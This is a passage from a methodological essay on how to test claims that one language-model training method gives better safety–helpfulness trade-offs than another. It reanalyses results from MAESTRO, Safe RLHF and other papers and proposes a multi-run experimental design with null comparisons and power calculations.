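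RACO's fronts avoid this problem because they show every setting. Their scores come from two grading models that *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes, one for helpfulness and one for harm. On test pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with human preferences 74% of the time and the harm model 70%. The description of RACO's safety experiments mentions no repeated training runs, so the fronts support claims only about how these graders score the particular models that were trained.

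*Safe RLHF* compared a single model with a curve. Its method adjusts the weight on harm during training, raising it when the model is too harmful and lowering it when the model is safe enough. The older method keeps the weight fixed, and the researchers tried seven values between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4's verdicts, the model with the adjustable weight improved on its starting point more than the models with moderate fixed weights. If that model meets a goal that none of the seven meets, the result is more convincing because the older method had seven chances to meet it by luck, though the result still applies to only one trained model.

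### Spreads over runs and spreads over answers

MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one adjustable model, concentrating on the reward weights where the model currently does worst. The paper reports the means and standard deviations of four measures over five seeds, so a reader can check its claims. The measures are hypervolume, the average return over the eleven reward weights, the lowest of those returns, and the gap between the highest and lowest. The return at each weight is the weighted sum of the model's two rewards when the prompt asks for that weight.

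| Measure | MAESTRO | Closest rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | 10.590 ± 0.221 | Bone Soups, 9.475 ± 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Average return, harmless–helpful | 1.320 ± 0.040 | Bone Soups, 1.124 ± 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Worst return, harmless–helpful | 0.760 ± 0.029 | Bone Soups, 0.407 ± 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Best-to-worst gap, harmless–helpful (lower is better) | 1.161 ± 0.016 | Panacea, 1.245 ± 0.066 | about 0.045 |
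| Hypervolume, summarization | 1.478 ± 0.111 | Bone Soups, 1.470 ± 0.026 | about 0.9 |

The paper doesn't report p-values, but they can be worked out from its means and standard deviations. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so every MAESTRO run had a harmless–helpful hypervolume of at least 10.14, and every Bone Soups run had at most 9.69. Since the two sets don't overlap, a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with five runs per method. The same argument works for the next two rows, and for the other methods compared with MAESTRO on those three measures. The differences remain significant after correcting for comparing MAESTRO with four methods, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

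For the last two rows the sets may overlap, so the p-values come from a t-test. The evidence for a smaller gap between best-served and worst-served weights is borderline and would not be significant after the same correction. The lead in summarization hypervolume is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.05. An 80% chance of detecting a real lead that small would require about 1,600 runs of each method. The paper claims the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. This is true of the averages, but the data support a real lead on only two pairs.

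It is unclear from the table captions whether the five seeds are five training runs or five rounds of sampling answers, and only training runs support a claim about the method. The tables also omit MORLHF, the older method that trains a separate model for every weight, so the claim that MAESTRO "matches or exceeds" MORLHF is based on charts. To show that MAESTRO at least matches it, the researchers would need repeated runs of both methods and a non-inferiority margin.

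*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the ± sign differently, to give the standard deviation over test answers. The paper's method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, temporarily ignores a loss on one objective when the others gain enough from it. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the larger model trained this way got an average grade of 7.49 ± 2.53 out of 10 from a judge model, and a rival called GAPO got 7.03 ± 2.75. The overlap between these ranges doesn't show that the models are about equally good, because the standard error of an average over 500 prompts is much smaller than the standard deviation. The standard deviations also pool the helpfulness and harmlessness grades, so they include the difference between the average helpfulness grade and the average harmlessness grade.

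It is better to test each score separately.

| Score | Consensus model | GAPO model | Lead | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 9.28 ± 1.58 | 8.87 ± 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| Helpfulness | 5.71 ± 1.98 | 5.18 ± 2.01 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 4.2 |

Both leads are far above the one-sided threshold of 1.645, even without pairing the prompts. The data therefore support the claim that, according to this judge, one trained model dominates the other at this setting. A claim about the training methods would need repeated training runs.

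One of the paper's checks suggests that the variation between runs could be large. Tan and colleagues set their method's main parameter to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 5, and the sum of the humour and helpfulness rewards was 2.68, 2.72, 1.66, 2.38 and 1.77 respectively. They interpret this as favouring low values. The parameter may have such an uneven effect, but noise between runs could also produce these uneven results. Training several seeds at each value would help to distinguish the two explanations.

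### Measures that depend on the methods compared

Tan and colleagues also report inverted generational distance, using a reference front built from the best points of all the methods compared. They report that the new method's front encloses all the others. If so, the reference front contains only the new method's points, so that method's distance is zero by construction and the measure repeats what the chart already shows.

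Another of their measures, preference compliance, is the cosine of the angle between the weights a user asks for and the rewards the model gets. It depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model. With equal weights, rewards of 2 and 0.5 give a compliance of 0.86. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the answers and their order unchanged but raises the compliance to nearly 1.

MAESTRO's hypervolume has a milder version of this problem. Lee and colleagues put the reference point slightly below the lowest reward that any method received at any weight, so adding or removing a method can move it. The hypervolume also can't show whether the fronts cross. The other measures give a hint, because a method's worst return plus its best-to-worst gap equals its return at the weight where it does best.

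| Method, harmless–helpful | Worst return | Gap | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.92 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.33 |

Bone Soups' return averages 2.41 at the weight where it performs best. MAESTRO's return at that weight can't be higher than its own best, which averages 1.92. A user with that preference would get a higher return from Bone Soups, unless MAESTRO does much better at that weight when the prompt specifies a different one. The fronts therefore probably cross, although the paper describes MAESTRO's as the outermost. MAESTRO's small gap is also partly due to its lower best return, so it is not purely an advantage.

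The comparisons support a claim about averages and worst cases rather than dominance. On both BeaverTails pairs of objectives, MAESTRO has a higher average return than the four other methods, and it does better at its worst-served weight than they do at theirs. This may matter more than dominance to a developer who doesn't know which weights users will choose.

### Trend lines and random mixtures

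Plaut, by contrast, concluded that no training configuration clearly improved both scores. Several features of the experiment show that the downward trend line between the scores (R² = 0.77) is more than a by-product of the scoring. The benchmark's original instructions for grading helpfulness essentially asked whether the agent had completed the task safely, so Plaut removed the references to safety. The two scores were then almost unrelated across the individual task attempts used for training (R² = 0.01). Some attempts scored well on both, so the models had good examples to learn from. Plaut also scored each trained model with a judge that had not supplied the training grades.

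Failing to see an improvement does not show that there is none. Each seed also determined which 72 of the 144 tasks were used for testing. Three random halves cover about 126 different tasks on average, which is few for detecting small gains on a scale from 0 to 3. To support the claim that there is no improvement, a researcher could choose the smallest improvement that would matter, such as 0.2 points on both scores. Then, for each configuration, the upper confidence limit for the smaller of its two gains over the starting model would need to be below 0.2.

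The conclusion is also specific to direct preference optimisation, a training algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse examples. Plaut notes that methods designed for several objectives may do better, so the result does not contradict the papers on RACO or MAESTRO.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) also uses a line as its baseline. It routes prompts between two existing models, a Primary that might be more helpful or cheaper and a Guardian that is more cautious or more accurate. The Primary first scores a list of possible actions. If the highest-scoring action leads all the others by more than a threshold λ, the system takes it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the actions within λ of the top score. Raising λ gives the Guardian more influence, so varying λ traces a trade-off curve without retraining.

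The user sets a limit α on the average loss, where the loss is how far the best remaining action falls below the Guardian's own first choice, by the Guardian's scores. With *n* calibration prompts and losses between 0 and 1, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(*n* × average loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 400 prompts and a limit of 0.10, the average loss on those prompts must be at most 0.0978. The small margin allows for uncertainty about the next prompt, so the expected loss on a new prompt of the same kind is at most 0.10. This guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so a particular sample can give a threshold that is too lax. It also depends on the Guardian's judgment and does not cover attackers who choose prompts unlike those in the sample.

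Overman and Bayati compare their router with random routing between the two models at the same cost, and report that theirs is more accurate. Random routing, which gives the straight line between the two models, is the right minimum standard. Beating it shows that the Primary's scores carry information about which prompts need the Guardian, but not that the router is better than other routers. Overman and Bayati say they do not claim to outperform systems built specifically to save costs. Both models are fixed, so this comparison needs no new training seeds.

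### A design for comparing two training methods

None of these studies reports an attainment function, but HW-GPT-Bench used attainment surfaces to compare language model architectures by accuracy and hardware demands. The same tools could support a claim about safety and helpfulness in an experiment like the following comparison of a new training method with an old one.

1. Before training, write down the claim, such as "the new method attains the goal (90, 75) more often". Also fix the region to show in charts, such as safety scores from 85 to 95. Decide how to treat failures: a run that crashes for reasons unrelated to the method can start again, while a run that diverges counts as attaining nothing.
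2. Tune both methods with the same amount of computation, on prompts that play no further part. Then train each method ten times with new seeds, and test every run at the same eleven weights.
3. Give all the runs the same 3,000 harmful and 3,000 benign prompts. Use 1,000 of each to choose a setting for the goal, and the other 2,000 to score it.
4. Have two judges from different developers grade every answer without knowing which method produced it. Neither judge should have played a part in training, and both should follow a written rule for partial refusals.
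5. Have people label 500 answers per method on each score, 50 from each run, using the same prompts for both methods.
6. Compare the old method with itself, using the same procedure.
7. Count the runs of each method that attain the goal, and apply the test that matches the claim.

Step 3 needs a rule for choosing settings. One possibility is to calculate how far each setting exceeds each of the two targets on the selection prompts, then pick the setting whose smaller surplus is largest. The run attains the goal if that setting also meets both targets on the test prompts.

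Tuning needs the same care. The RACO paper chose the strength of its method's correction separately for different model families, and a fair comparison would tune the competing methods in a similar way. Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate for one of the methods they compared with MAESTRO using prompts kept separate from the final test, as step 2 requires.

The claim should hold under both judges. Requiring both results needs no correction for multiple testing. The human labels are used to check whether the judges favour one method. If a judge is wrong about 10% of answers, the standard error of the difference between its average signed errors on the two methods is at most √(0.1/500 + 0.1/500), or 2 percentage points. This check can therefore detect a bias of 6 points fairly reliably, but could easily miss one of 3 points. If the lead is small, people will have to label more answers.

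### Comparing a method with itself

A null comparison applies the whole procedure to two things known to be the same. Any difference must come from chance or a fault in the procedure. Versions that take few resources to run catch different faults from those that take many.

In the version that needs the fewest resources, the same ten models answer the test prompts again and the judge grades the new answers as a separate batch. Both batches use the same training seeds, so the noise from the seeds cancels. If a tenth of the 2,000 safety verdicts change at random, the difference between batches has a standard error of 0.7 points for one model and about 0.2 points for the average over ten. The check has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.6 points, which might occur if the provider updated the judge between batches.

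For win rates, the judge can compare two sets of answers from the same model. Each set should win about half the time, and with 83 questions and no ties, its win rate would be between 39% and 61% in about 95% of experiments. Most of RACO's 24 win rates are in that range.

In the version that takes more compute, the team trains ten more runs of the old method using the new method's software, with only the new method's defining feature turned off. It then compares these runs with the original ten as if they came from a third method. A difference would suggest that something else in the software, such as data order or training length, affects the scores. Splitting the original ten runs into two groups of five would not reveal such an effect, because all ten used the same software.

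A procedure that passes the expensive check may still be unsound, because with ten runs on each side the check can miss faults smaller than the differences the main comparison can detect. A single failure doesn't prove that the procedure is faulty either, since a correct procedure fails the check up to 5% of the time.

### What ten runs per method can detect

Different claims need different tests, and some tests require a larger difference than others. The last column of the table below gives the true difference that each test would detect about 80% of the time, with ten runs per method and a 5% significance level.

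| Claim | Test | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| The new method attains one named goal more often | One-sided permutation test at that goal | 80% of runs against 20% |
| It attains each of three named goals more often | The same test at each goal, all of which must pass | 85% against 15%, if the tests are independent |
| The methods differ at some goal | Largest-gap test | At least 88% against 12% |
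| The new method has a higher mean hypervolume above a fixed reference point | One-sided permutation test on hypervolume | About 1.2 standard deviations between runs |

For one named goal, a lead of five runs is always enough for statistical significance. If seven of the new method's runs and two of the old method's attain the goal, the p-value is 0.035. If the counts are seven and three, the p-value is 0.089, which is not significant. A lead of four runs is enough only when the counts are four and zero or ten and six.

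For example, suppose every run meets the helpfulness target and safety scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. If the new method averages 90 and the old one 85, about 80% of the new method's runs and 20% of the old one's reach a safety target of 87.5. The design can therefore detect a 5-point lead when the target is halfway between the two averages. With a target of 80, nearly all runs of both methods succeed, and the design would miss the same 5-point lead. A team can use a few pilot runs to help avoid a target that is too easy or too hard, as long as the target still matters to deployers and the pilot runs don't count in the final test.

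A test on average scores is more sensitive. With the same variation and ten runs per method, it can detect a lead of about 3.5 points in mean safety, but it supports only a claim about averages.

Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in harmless–helpful hypervolume was more than six standard deviations, so five seeds were plenty. Even ten runs can take relatively little compute. Based on the processor times Lee and colleagues report, ten runs each of MAESTRO and Bone Soups would take about 280 hours in total, less than three MORLHF sweeps.

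The permutation tests treat the prompts as fixed, so the team should also bootstrap runs and prompts together and report an interval for the difference in attainment at each named goal. Charts of the two EAFs and their difference within the chosen region would let deployers look up their own goals, but the team would need a new experiment to confirm any surprising result in those charts.

The team should also publish every operating point of every run. For an experiment the size of MAESTRO's, that is only 55 pairs of scores per method. Readers could then compute attainment functions, move the reference point or check whether the fronts cross. They can't do any of this with means and standard deviations alone.

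### What one training run can support

A team that can run each method only once can still make a useful claim about the two resulting models. It could fix three pairs of matching settings in advance and run the same six paired tests as for fronts A and B. Suppose there are 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, and the two models get different verdicts on 15% of each set. Each lead then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If all six true leads are 3 points and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all six is about 80%.

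The comparison would support the statement "At these settings, our model was safer and more helpful than the older model on prompts like these." If the new model is not clearly ahead on safety, the team can claim superiority on helpfulness and non-inferiority on safety. The team would still need more runs to claim that "our method produces safer and more helpful models."

A single run of a new method can still show a difference if many runs of the old method are available. Suppose other researchers have published models from 19 runs of the old method, and the team can test them on its own prompts. If the new method were no different, its single run would have a one-in-twenty chance of beating all 19 on a measure chosen in advance. Beating them all therefore gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. This is evidence that the methods differ, provided that the team did not train several models with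 the new method and report the best. One run doesn't show how much the new method's results vary, so a second run could still be worse than most of the 19.
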